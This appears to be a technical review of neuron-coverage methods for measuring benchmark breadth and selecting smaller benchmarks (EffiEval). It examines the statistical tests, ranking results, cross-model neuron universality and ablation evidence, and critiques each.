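A count of abilities should not depend on how long the items are. Cao and colleagues split their items into short and long at half the maximum length, and compared the two groups at 600, 900 and 1,200 items. Using the Mann–Whitney U test, they ranked the values from both groups together and checked whether one group's values ranked higher more often than chance would explain. They found no significant difference at any size.

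This result is reassuring, but it is partly due to the counting rule, which gives longer answers no more places in the quota than shorter ones. If each token had its own quota, answer length would very likely affect coverage.

To test the effect of difficulty, Cao and colleagues used MATH, whose makers grade its problems from level 1 to level 5, and drew 200, 400 or 600 problems at a time. Problems from level 5 alone had lower coverage than problems drawn equally from all five levels. They conclude that making items harder does not by itself raise coverage, and that difficulty is largely independent of the breadth of abilities a set draws on.

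The result fits a measure of breadth, since uniformly hard problems may well require fewer kinds of skill than problems of varied difficulty. But a mixture of levels has the same built-in advantage as a mixture of subjects. Comparing level 5 alone with level 1 alone, with the same branches of mathematics in each, is more informative.

Difficulty does affect measures of a model's internal activity other than coverage. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) made tasks harder in four controlled ways and examined the last hidden state, the vector a model produces just before it scores the next token. In all four, harder inputs concentrated activity in fewer of the vector's dimensions. The effect was noisy for single examples but consistent across whole datasets. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) measured how many feed-forward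 activations researchers could remove from Google's Gemma models before performance suffered. Tasks with higher accuracy tended to tolerate more removal, but there was no clear trend. Neither paper measures coverage, but together they suggest that a count with a fixed quota may not change with difficulty even when the model's internal activity does.

Easy and hard problems that test the same skill may activate much the same neurons, in which case a count of activated neurons would not distinguish a school exercise from an olympiad problem. Testers therefore need another measure of a benchmark's difficulty.

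### Correct and incorrect answers

Coverage includes the neurons activated for wrong answers as well as right ones. If wrong answers activated more neurons, a benchmark could have high coverage because the model often answered incorrectly. Both main papers tested for this. Cao and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses and repeated the comparison with seven models. On each of four benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured the coverage of a sample of correct responses and a sample of incorrect ones, each 10% of the size of the smaller group, and did this ten times. Neither paper found a significant difference in coverage.

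Cao and colleagues conclude from this that the index is reliable whether or not the model's answers are correct, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it is independent of performance. The test cannot support conclusions this strong, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, especially with so few draws. With ten values in each group there are 100 possible pairings, and the test reaches significance at the usual 5% level only if one group has the higher value in at least 77 of them. It would therefore often miss a modest but real difference.

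Some of the draws were also small. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers about 86.5% of GSM8K correctly, which leaves about 178 wrong answers, so a 10% draw contains only 18. More repetitions would not fix this, because they would add no new items and would only make the test more sensitive to any gap, however small, between these particular groups of items. To argue for equality, the researchers would have to state the largest difference they consider harmless and show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that limit.

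The limit of 448 active neurons per answer in Llama-3.1-8B also restricts how much coverage can differ between groups of answers. Two groups of equal size can differ only in how many of those places go to repeated neurons, within an answer or between answers. If a model used a wider range of neurons when it was failing, this count would miss most of the increase.

The groups also contain different questions. The questions a model gets wrong may be harder or come disproportionately from certain subjects, and either difference could change coverage enough to mask an effect of correctness. Comparing several answers to the same question avoids this problem.

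In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen and colleagues compared the neurons activated by correct and incorrect answers. They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, write 64 answers to each problem in AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024. To decide which neurons counted as activated, they gave each token its own cut-off instead of a shared quota. Correct answers activated substantially fewer distinct neurons than incorrect ones. They also activated fewer when compared at the same number of tokens, so length alone did not explain the difference.

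They then used the count to choose answers. From the 64 answers to each question, the method picks the one with the fewest active neurons. Each cell below gives the average accuracy of all 64 answers, followed by the accuracy of the picked ones, in per cent:

| Model | AIME24 and AIME25 | GPQA (science) | HumanEval (code) | LiveCodeBench (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74.6 → 85.0 | 66.3 → 66.7 | 96.0 → 92.7 | 61.9 → 58.1 | 84.6 → 83.8 |
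| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 → 75.0 | 58.1 → 61.1 | 92.1 → 90.2 | 58.5 → 59.3 | 83.7 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.7 → 61.7 | 59.2 → 60.6 | 90.8 → 91.5 | 34.1 → 31.1 | 75.4 → 75.0 |

On mathematics and science, choosing the answer that activated the fewest neurons beat the average every time. The gains on GPQA are small, and the two AIME sets have only 60 problems between them, so ten percentage points amount to six problems. The method always chooses among answers to the same question, so the gains can't be explained by easy questions activating fewer neurons. It also worked when Chen and colleagues counted neurons in only the first 32 tokens of each answer and let the model finish the chosen one. The three models then scored 80.0%, 76.7% and 61.7% on AIME, all above their averages. Answer length could not have affected these choices, because every count covered 32 tokens.

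On code, the same choice did worse than the average in seven of nine cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because programming problems have many valid solutions and require broader knowledge. They attribute the extra neurons in wrong mathematical answers to the model repeatedly changing its strategy. Both explanations are plausible, but a high count would then indicate floundering in mathematics and necessary knowledge in programming.

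The count also rose with entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about its next token. The 64 answers all respond to the same problem, which requires the same abilities each time, so the differences in their counts must come from how the model reached each answer. At least under this token-level rule, the number of active neurons depends partly on the attempt, although capability coverage is supposed to be a property of the items.

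The two sets of results need not conflict. When Chen and colleagues used a pooled quota of 2,000 neurons per answer, the difference between correct and incorrect answers became less clear, and the two main papers use an even tighter quota. The pooled quota makes coverage less sensitive to correctness, which is convenient for measuring benchmarks, but only because it discards the neurons in which the difference appeared.

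Correct answers can also involve more active components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied attention heads, the components of attention layers, and focused on those that different prompts for the same task have in common. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these shared heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. The paper concludes that some errors occur because the right components are not active enough. This result does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because heads are not feed-forward neurons, but it weakens any general rule that links low activity to correct answers.

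### The Utility Law and its exceptions

Cao and colleagues use the index mainly to compare models, and here they assume that correctness and coverage are related. According to their *Utility Law*, the share of a model's neurons active on a fixed set of items falls as the model's underlying ability increases. The logarithmic curve in the previous section expresses this law. On that curve, the index is 14.7% at an accuracy of 25% and 12.2% at an accuracy of 50%, and it falls by about 2.45 percentage points each time accuracy doubles. They excluded models specialised for coding or mathematics when they fitted the curve.

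The two Qwen2.5 models that conflicted with this idea on MMLU also conflict with it on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an accuracy of 84.5% and an index of 2.3%, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has an accuracy of 84.7%, about three more correct answers, and an index of 5.3%. On all seven benchmarks, the larger model's index is 1.8 to 2.3 times the smaller model's, whichever model is more accurate. Such a steady ratio looks more like a difference in how the two networks distribute computation across neurons, or in how the quota affects them, than a difference in ability.

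The law also fails during much of training. Cao and colleagues measured published intermediate versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B. Between 0.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of training text, its MMLU accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.2%, while its index rose from 16.7% to 25.6% instead of falling. They call this stage "accumulating". The index fell as accuracy rose only towards the end of training, in a stage they call "evolving". The other two possibilities are "coarsening", when accuracy falls and the index rises, and "collapsing", when both fall.

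These names are useful for describing training, but because every combination has a label, no result can count against the scheme. Some of the published results also fit the accompanying explanations badly. Cao and colleagues report collapse only in models they deliberately trained on test questions, but their figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version specialised for mathematics, show the same pattern on BBH. Its accuracy is 29.1%, compared with 66.0% for the general model, and its index is 3.7%, compared with 6.6%.

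*Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the measurements to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Within the model families compared, later models had higher overall accuracy and a lower index, as the law predicts. But when DeepSeek developed its V2 model into a version with more emphasis on coding, the index rose from 4.9% to 6.3% on MBPP and from 2.7% to 3.3% on HumanEval. The formula for these models also divides by the number of neurons in all the experts, including those the router hardly uses, so differences in design can change the index without any change in ability.

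To support the law further, Cao and colleagues ranked nine models by accuracy divided by the square root of the index, and compared the result with a reference ranking. The average Spearman correlation was 0.894, compared with 0.864 for a ranking by accuracy alone. However, they had arranged the reference ranking by hand, guided by their own plot of accuracy against the index. This favors a score that includes the index, so the small improvement is weak evidence that the index identifies more capable models.

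### One number, two readings

A low index can indicate an able model when models are compared on the same items, and a high index can indicate a broad benchmark when benchmarks with the same number of items are compared on the same model. These readings are compatible. The two Qwen models' indices differ by a factor of about two, but the seven benchmarks rank in the same order on both, from HumanEval at the bottom to MMLU at the top. Much of that order comes from benchmark size, as the previous section showed, but the agreement at least suggests that a model's general tendency to activate many neurons need not distort comparisons between benchmarks on that model.

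The readings conflict when one benchmark is harder for a model than another. Suppose a model gets 80% right on an old set of 1,000 questions and 40% on a new set of 1,000, and the new set activates more neurons. The index may be higher for the new set because its questions require a wider range of abilities, or because the model activates more neurons on questions that are hard for it, as Chen and colleagues observed in mathematics.

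Interpreting higher coverage as greater breadth therefore assumes that correctness has little effect on coverage, and the published tests are too weak to establish that. A tester can reduce the risk of mistaking failures for breadth by computing coverage twice, once on equal numbers of correctly answered items from each benchmark and once on equal numbers of incorrectly answered ones. If the new benchmark has higher coverage in both comparisons, the model's failures are unlikely to be the main reason. Testing the effect of wording would still require the controlled experiment described above.

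## Choosing a smaller benchmark by neuron coverage

Evaluating a single model on a large benchmark such as HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests, can take more than 500 hours of GPU time. Wang and colleagues designed EffiEval to reduce the computation needed by keeping only the items that together activate as many neurons as possible. They choose the items with one model, the *indicator model*, and then use this subset to test other models.

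Wang and colleagues' experiments also test the argument for counting neurons. If neurons stand for capabilities and models share those capabilities, a subset of the benchmark that covers most of one model's neurons should be able to replace the full benchmark for other models too. They judge this mainly by whether the subset ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark.

### The greedy rule

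Choosing the items is a *maximum coverage problem*: given many sets, pick k of them so that their union is as large as possible. Here, each set contains the neurons active on one item. Checking every possible subset is out of the question, since there are more than 10¹⁵² ways to choose 100 of GSM8K's 1,319 items. EffiEval instead uses a greedy rule, which takes the best available item at each step:

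1. The indicator model answers every item in the full benchmark, and the researchers record which neurons are active on each.
2. They start the subset with the item that activates the most neurons.
3. They add the item that contributes the most new neurons.
4. They repeat step 3 until the subset reaches a set size or a chosen relative coverage, usually 80%.

For example, suppose a benchmark has four items that activate eight neurons between them:

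| Item | Active neurons | New neurons at step one | New neurons at step two | New neurons at step three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | chosen | chosen |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | chosen |
| D | 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The rule selects A first, then C, because C adds two new neurons while B and D add only one each. The subset now covers seven of the eight neurons, or 87.5%, so a tester aiming for 80% would stop. To reach 100%, the tester could add either B or D, because both activate neuron 6.

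A and C are not the best possible pair, since B and C cover all eight neurons. But there is a limit to how far the greedy rule can fall short. Suppose the best subset of k items covers M neurons and the greedy subset has covered c so far. The best subset then contains at least M − c neurons that the greedy subset lacks. These are spread over k items, so at least one item would add (M − c)/k neurons or more, and the greedy rule picks an item at least as good as that one. Each step therefore shrinks the shortfall to at most (1 − 1/k) of its previous size. After k steps,

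neurons covered ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × M ≥ (1 − 1/e) × M ≈ 0.63 × M

where e is about 2.718. For two items, the limit is 75%, or six neurons in the example, and the rule found seven.

This guarantee applies to coverage of neurons, not of abilities. It would also hold for a tester who picked questions to cover as many different words as possible. The indicator model still has to answer the full benchmark once, so the method only saves work on models tested afterwards.

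### Ranking 17 models with 100 items

Wang and colleagues tested EffiEval on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, usually with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the indicator. Their 17 models ranged from Llama-2-7B-Chat to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (They counted Qwen3-8B twice, with and without its reasoning mode.) To compare the ranking from a subset with the ranking from the full benchmark, they used Kendall's tau:

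τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that about seven pairs are in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues compared EffiEval with random choice, with K-means clustering, which groups questions with similar meanings and picks from each group, and with two published subsets, tinyBenchmarks and metabench. Both subsets were built using item response theory, a statistical method that uses past answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. tinyBenchmarks groups questions with similar estimates and picks representatives, while metabench discards questions that do little to separate models. Wang and colleagues say such methods need results from 400 to 5,000 models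 on a single dataset, whereas EffiEval needs only the indicator's answers.

The table gives tau for each method at the same number of items. For HellaSwag, the indicator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because Llama refused to answer some of the questions.

| Benchmark | Items | Random | K-means | Published subset | EffiEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 0.874 | 0.870 | 0.796 (tinyBenchmarks) | 0.959 |
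| ARC-Challenge | 100 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.851 (tinyBenchmarks) | 0.874 |
| HellaSwag | 100 | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.912 (tinyBenchmarks) | 0.925 |
| MMLU | 100 | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.878 (tinyBenchmarks) | 0.891 |
| GSM8K | 237 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.893 (metabench) | 0.937 |
| ARC-Challenge | 145 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.937 (metabench) | 0.878 |
| HellaSwag | 93 | 0.911 | 0.919 | 0.855 (metabench) | 0.928 |
| MMLU | 96 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.933 (metabench) | 0.885 |

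EffiEval beat random choice in every row. With 100 GSM8K items, it put about three pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with about nine for random choice. On MMLU, it misordered about seven pairs, compared with ten for random choice. metabench did clearly better than EffiEval on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, misordering four or five pairs compared with about eight for EffiEval.

Most of EffiEval's leads over random choice are small compared with the noise. Each random figure is an average over five draws. At 100 items the standard deviation between draws was 0.036 to 0.048, so each average is uncertain by about 0.02. The lead on GSM8K (0.085) is several times that. The leads on ARC-Challenge (0.009) and HellaSwag (0.015) are smaller than the uncertainty, and the lead on MMLU (0.033) is only somewhat larger.

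Even on GSM8K, the lead shrinks quickly as the subset grows:

| GSM8K items | Random | EffiEval | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.874 | 0.959 | 0.085 |
| 140 | 0.895 | 0.937 | 0.042 |
| 237 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.024 |
| 446 | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.017 |

The greedy rule builds each larger subset by adding items to a smaller one, so the 140-item subset contains the 100-item subset, apart from chance differences between runs. The 40 added items raised neuron coverage but lowered tau from 0.959 to 0.937, so the result at 100 items may be partly luck.

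Wang and colleagues computed tau for each random draw and averaged the results, which shows how well a typical single draw performs. Repeated sampling therefore didn't effectively enlarge the subset and favor random choice, as they suggest. It would have done so if they had combined the draws before ranking the models.

They also count EffiEval's stability in its favour. With 100 GSM8K items, the standard deviation of tau between runs was 0.012, compared with 0.046 for random choice. However, EffiEval mostly picks the same items each time, which would keep tau stable even if those items ranked the models badly. Of the GSM8K items it chose in at least one of five runs, 60.5% were chosen in all five.

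Their separability measure has the same weakness. It is the share of model pairs whose score ranges do not overlap across 50 repeated selections, so it favors methods that keep picking the same items. EffiEval's separability on GSM8K was 83.8%, compared with 55.2% for random choice. On HellaSwag, where only 5.9% of the items it chose appeared in every run, its separability was 73.5%, below the 77.9% for K-means.

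EffiEval is less suitable for estimating a model's score. With 100 GSM8K items, its scores differed from full-benchmark scores by an average of 4.07 percentage points, compared with 2.88 for random selection and 2.12 for tinyBenchmarks. Wang and colleagues consider rankings more important because scores change with the mix of topics and the difficulty of the questions. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an EffiEval subset alone is not enough for a developer who needs to know whether a model reaches 80%.

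### Larger subsets and other indicators

Testers can keep adding items until the subset reaches 80% relative coverage, instead of fixing the number of items in advance. This took 125 items on HellaSwag, or 1.2% of the benchmark, but 2,082 on MMLU, or 14.8%. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that benchmarks differ greatly in how much information each item contains. However, the two figures come from different indicator models, Qwen and Llama, which may explain some of the difference.

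At 80% coverage, the MMLU subset had 2,082 items and included all 57 subjects, whereas tinyBenchmarks and metabench, with about 100 items each, included 46 and 37. The difference in subjects is a weak argument for choosing items by their neurons, because the subset is so much larger. A random draw of 2,082 MMLU items would miss a given subject with 100 questions about once in ten million draws. If all 57 subjects were the same size, 100 random items would cover about 47 of them, roughly as many as tinyBenchmarks.

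The next table gives tau for the subset sizes that reached 80% coverage. The last three columns give tau for subsets of the same size that Wang and colleagues chose with different indicators.

| Benchmark | Items | Random | K-means | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 446 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.952 |
| ARC-Challenge | 332 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
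| HellaSwag | 125 | 0.911 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.923 | 0.959 |
| MMLU | 2,082 | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.888 | 0.912 |

Nine of the twelve EffiEval subsets beat random choice, but only seven beat K-means, which uses only the text of the questions. On GSM8K and MMLU, K-means came within 0.005 of the Llama indicator. Much of EffiEval's gain over random choice at these sizes may therefore come simply from avoiding similar questions.

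Llama's low result on HellaSwag comes from its refusals to answer. When a model refuses, its active neurons reflect the refusal and are a poor measure of the common sense that the question tests. A tester can find this problem by reading the indicator's answers.

The MMLU results are more worrying because nothing so obvious went wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B as the indicator, about eight pairs of models were in the wrong order on the subset, compared with about two on a randomly chosen subset. Scores on the subset differed from scores on the full benchmark by 10.85 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues attribute the low correlation to relatively simple questions in the subset, which make it hard to tell models apart. They conclude that changing the indicator still works "in most cases", but a tester who has not run the full benchmark cannot tell whether it has worked in a new case.

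They also tried choosing the subset size by looking for 200 consecutive sizes at which tau stayed steady and above 0.9. This method can be useful for studying old benchmarks, but it requires the full-benchmark rankings that a tester is trying to avoid computing. On ARC-Challenge, it produced a subset of 409 items with a tau of 0.941, lower than the 0.956 from 332 items.

### Similar rankings do not imply similar coverage

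Suppose a subset does preserve the ranking. It is tempting to conclude that it covers the same capabilities as the full benchmark, but the published subsets of MMLU count against this. Wang and colleagues measured their relative coverage with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| MMLU subset | Items | Relative coverage | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 11.5% | 0.858 |
| K-means | 100 | 10.9% | 0.865 |
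| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 11.0% | 0.878 |
| metabench | 96 | 10.6% | 0.933 |

metabench had the lowest coverage and the best ranking, while random choice had the highest coverage and the worst ranking. The differences in coverage are too small to suggest that covering fewer neurons helps. But they do show that a subset can leave out almost nine tenths of the neurons active on MMLU and still rank the models well.

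The greedy rule chose 2,082 MMLU items to cover Qwen2.5-7B's neurons, so they almost certainly covered more of them than a random draw of the same size, yet they ranked the models worse. High coverage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking.

Rankings are easy to preserve when models differ widely in general ability. GPT-4o will beat Llama-2-7B-Chat on almost any sample of school questions, so ranking them correctly doesn't show whether the sample includes law or anatomy. A harder test would use models with similar overall scores but different strengths.

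Wang and colleagues noticed that on MMLU, 60% coverage was already enough to produce rankings close to those from the full benchmark. They suggest that some capabilities are closely related even though different neurons control them. If so, leaving out one of two related capabilities would hardly change the ranking, and a benchmark could lose much of its breadth without tau falling.

They also question whether a smaller benchmark should reproduce the full benchmark's ranking. Some benchmarks test the same capability repeatedly, so a subset chosen for coverage will change the balance between capabilities and may therefore rank models differently.

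For example, suppose a benchmark has 900 algebra questions and 100 geometry questions. Model A gets 80% of the algebra and 40% of the geometry right, and model B gets 76% and 70%. On the full benchmark, A wins by 76.0% to 75.4%. On a subset with equal numbers of algebra and geometry questions, B wins by 73% to 60%. The subset reverses the ranking, but it is arguably a better test of mathematics.

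This reply is sound, but it weakens the evidence both for and against EffiEval. If a low tau can be a sign of better coverage, a high tau is not evidence that coverage is good. Testers need another check, such as expert labels for what each question requires.

### Coverage computed from scores

Researchers can also measure a benchmark's coverage without looking inside a model. Wang (2026), who is not one of EffiEval's developers, does this in *The Evaluation Blind Spot* using ideas from stereology, the study of how much slices of an object reveal about the whole. Wang treats the scores on each of 12 benchmarks as a slice through the models' capabilities.

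The first step is to ask how many independent things the benchmarks measure. If λ₁ to λ₁₂ are the amounts of variation in scores along 12 independent directions (the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix), the effective number of dimensions is

d = 12² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₁₂²)

The value of d would be 1 if scores on the 12 benchmarks were perfectly correlated (one eigenvalue of 12 and the rest zero) and 12 if they were uncorrelated (every eigenvalue equal to 1). Across 295 models, d was only 2.11, but it rose to 4.80 for the better half. Score differences in the full group mostly reflect a single general difference between weak and strong models, which helps explain why even small random subsets can rank a varied set of models well.

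The coverage of a set of benchmarks is then the share of the total variation in scores that lies in the directions the set spans. Jason Wang drew 200 random sets of six benchmarks and compared each set's coverage with how closely its ranking matched the ranking from all 12. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.09, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.19).

Choosing benchmarks greedily for coverage helped when the set was very small. With two benchmarks, tau was 0.706, against an average of 0.529 for random pairs. With seven, it was 0.774, slightly below the random average of 0.785. EffiEval's lead on GSM8K also shrank as the subset grew, but it didn't disappear.

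These results concern whole benchmarks and scores, so they cannot directly show what happens when a tester chooses individual items by the neurons they activate. The paper's theory also warrants caution, because one proposition conflicts with a simulation in the appendix. According to the proposition, the top two models are least likely to swap places when hidden capabilities vary equally in every direction, but in the simulation they swapped most often in that case. The correlation of 0.09 does not depend on the proposition, because it was calculated directly from the scores.

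Some researchers use "coverage" to mean agreement with results on the full benchmark, so their coverage figures aren't comparable with neuron coverage. *SimBA* (2025) defines a subset's coverage as the correlation between models' average win rates on the subset and on the full collection of datasets. By that definition, metabench's MMLU subset would probably have good coverage, although it activates only 10.6% of the neurons that the full benchmark does.

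### Rival methods

No independent group appears to have repeated the EffiEval experiments, so the evidence for the method comes from its developers. Several newer methods can also be used to choose a smaller benchmark, without counting neurons.

*Scales++* (2025) chooses items by their cognitive demands, much as Zhou and colleagues graded questions by the kinds of knowledge and reasoning they require. A language model annotates each item 16 times, or a trained predictor estimates the demands in one pass. Using 0.25% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmarks, the method predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. A tester measuring breadth can read the demands and dispute them, which is much harder with a list of neurons, but the quality of the result depends on the quality of the annotations.

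*Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) represents each prompt as a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together, and picks a set that avoids near neighbours. This addresses the problem in the algebra and geometry example, where a benchmark with too many questions from one domain gives that domain too much influence. The method resembles EffiEval, except that EffiEval measures similarity between a model's responses to the prompts rather than between the prompts themselves.

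Random choice is hard to beat in other comparisons too. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) tested ten selection methods on 18 models, using 12 to choose items and the other six to check the result. Scores on 200 random items had a correlation of 0.959 with full-benchmark scores. Over the full range of subset sizes, random choice did better than several more elaborate methods, including ones that learned which items to pick. A new selection method should therefore have to beat many random draws on models not used to choose the items.

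Other recent work uses neuron activity to choose training data. *MADS* (2026) turns activation states into tags and selects training examples to cover as many tags as possible, much like EffiEval. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) instead favours examples whose activation patterns resemble those of a target capability. Even if training on the chosen examples improves results, this would not show that the same neurons measure what a benchmark tests, because a good training example need not be a good test question.

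### Do different models have matching neurons?

EffiEval depends on the fourth premise of the argument for counting neurons, that what is covered in one model is covered in others. The simplest way this could be true is if models had matching neurons, each active on the same text as its counterpart.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons under favourable conditions in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activity correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens.

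With thousands of candidates, the best match may have a high correlation by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore randomly mixed the activities of the neurons in each layer, found the best match among the mixtures, and subtracted its correlation from that of the best real match. They called a neuron *universal* if the difference, averaged over the other four versions, was more than 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with about 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

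Universal neurons tend to be inactive most of the time and to respond to something recognisable. Some respond to medical text, which could help show what a benchmark covers. Others respond to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to a token's position in the text. A neuron that matches across models therefore doesn't necessarily represent an ability.

The minority of neurons that models share may still be important. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five versions of GPT-2 small and found that 5.7% of neurons were universal three quarters of the way through training. Setting these neurons' outputs to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the others changed them very little. The effect was strongest in the first layer, and the models were small, so the result may not hold for the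 models in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The percentage also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the share of universal neurons to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.4%. For a rough comparison, MMLU activates 18% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If 5.7% of that model's neurons were universal, they could make up at most a third of the neurons that MMLU activates. EffiEval gives the rest equal weight when it chooses items for other models.

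Larger models have more matching neurons, but the matches make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with up to about 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches R grew with the number of neurons x as

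R = c × xᵃ, with a between about 0.5 and 0.7

where c is a constant that depends on the models compared. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have only three to five times as many matches. Untrained networks had few matches and no steady growth, so the matching procedure alone does not explain the pattern.

The neurons that match can be very specific, especially in larger models. Dravid and colleagues used a single neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means perfect selection, while a JavaScript-related neuron without a match in the other model scored only 0.09. This is good evidence that some neurons represent the same thing in different models, although recognising JavaScript is not the same as being able to program in it.

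*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports more overlap, including between some models built on different language models. Setting the shared neurons' parameters to zero lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks much more than zeroing those of an equal number of random neurons. But several of the pairs were from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and in at least one pair, most of the shared neurons were in attention layers, which EffiEval does not count. The result is therefore only limited evidence that feed-forward coverage transfers between unrelated models.

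EffiEval could still work even if neurons don't correspond across models. Questions that activate overlapping sets of neurons in one model may also do so in another, even if the neurons themselves differ. A subset that covers one model's neurons would then also tend to cover the other's.

Researchers could test this by checking whether the 2,082 MMLU items chosen with Llama cover more of Qwen2.5-7B's active neurons than random sets of the same size do. They could also compute the Jaccard distance between every pair of items in each model and check whether the two sets of distances agree. Strong agreement would support the fourth premise even if few individual neurons matched between the models.

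## What happens when active neurons are switched off

To test whether a model depends on the neurons that are active on a benchmark, researchers switch them off and run the benchmark again. This method, known as *masking* or ablation, is needed because counting active neurons and comparing the counts with labels, grades or rankings cannot show whether the model depends on them. If the active neurons represent the abilities the benchmark requires, masking them should lower the model's score on that benchmark and on others that require the same abilities. Scores on unrelated benchmarks should hardly change.

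### Active neurons and necessary neurons

A neuron can be active without affecting the answer. Suppose a model is about to write "7", which leads the next most probable token by 2.0 points, and five active neurons each add 0.6 to that lead. If a researcher masks one of them, the lead shrinks to 1.4 and the answer stays the same. Masking four makes the lead −0.4, and the model writes something else. None of the five neurons seems necessary when tested one at a time, but the answer depends on them as a group.

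A necessary neuron can also fall below the threshold. For example, an early neuron might signal that a problem calls for subtraction, which later layers then use to find the right number. The early neuron does not directly raise the score of any number, so its contribution score is low and it may never be among the 14 neurons selected in its layer. Masking can reveal such a neuron because the model recomputes every later layer without its output.

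### Zero, mean and random

Masking replaces a neuron's value with a fixed number at every token. The usual choices are zero and the neuron's average value over some collection of text, and they test different things. Let m be the neuron's average value and d its deviation from that average at a given token, so that its value is h = m + d. With output vector v, the layer's output then changes by

zeroing: −(m + d) × v

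replacing by the mean: −d × v

If a neuron's value averages 10 and always lies between 9.8 and 10.2, replacing it with its mean changes it by at most 0.2, but zeroing it changes it by about 10. Later layers adapted to a nearly constant input during training and may fail without it, even if the neuron carried almost no information about the question. A large drop in benchmark score after zeroing may therefore come from disrupting these layers rather than from removing an ability the benchmark tests.

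The mean depends on the text used to compute it. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on arithmetic problems and 0 on everything else. Its average over arithmetic problems is 4, so replacing its value with that average would change nothing on those problems, and the neuron would look useless. A researcher who wants to remove what a neuron contributes to arithmetic should therefore average over a broad collection of text.

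Masking thousands of neurons may harm a model whichever ones they are, so researchers repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If masking the selected neurons does much more damage, they matter more than average. But this control cannot show what they are for, because masking either arithmetic neurons or neurons needed for every task could do more damage than masking random ones. A stricter control would mask neurons from the same layers that are about as active on other tasks as the selected neurons are on the tested one.

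A small drop is also hard to interpret, because other components can compensate for a masked neuron. Some may already push the model towards the same token, as in the example above. Later layers may respond more strongly than usual to the changed residual stream. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer, so when a large contribution disappears, the remaining ones grow. A model may therefore normally use a neuron but still answer correctly without it.

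### The ARC and GSM8K test

Cao and colleagues masked neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to check their counting rule. They selected one set using ARC-Challenge and another using GSM8K. They then raised the number of places per layer, masking the selected neurons and measuring accuracy on both benchmarks at each step. They do not say whether they set the neurons to zero or to their mean.

| Masked neurons | Effect on ARC | Effect on GSM8K |
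|---|---|---|
| Selected on ARC | rapid fall | rapid fall |
| Selected on GSM8K | gradual fall | sharp fall |
| Same number at random | much smaller fall | much smaller fall |

Accuracy on the two benchmarks fell along almost identical curves when the ARC neurons were masked. Cao and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to GSM8K being mainly mathematical, while ARC includes mathematical reasoning along with other things. Masking the ARC neurons would therefore remove the neurons GSM8K needs, while masking the GSM8K neurons would affect only part of ARC. They conclude that their threshold separates neurons associated with different capabilities.

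This experiment is the best evidence so far that the counting rule selects neurons that matter. The comparison with random masking makes it unlikely that the active neurons have no effect on performance. It is less certain that they represent particular capabilities. Cao and colleagues also used the experiment to justify their cut-off, so other benchmarks would give a fairer test of how well the cut-off separates capabilities.

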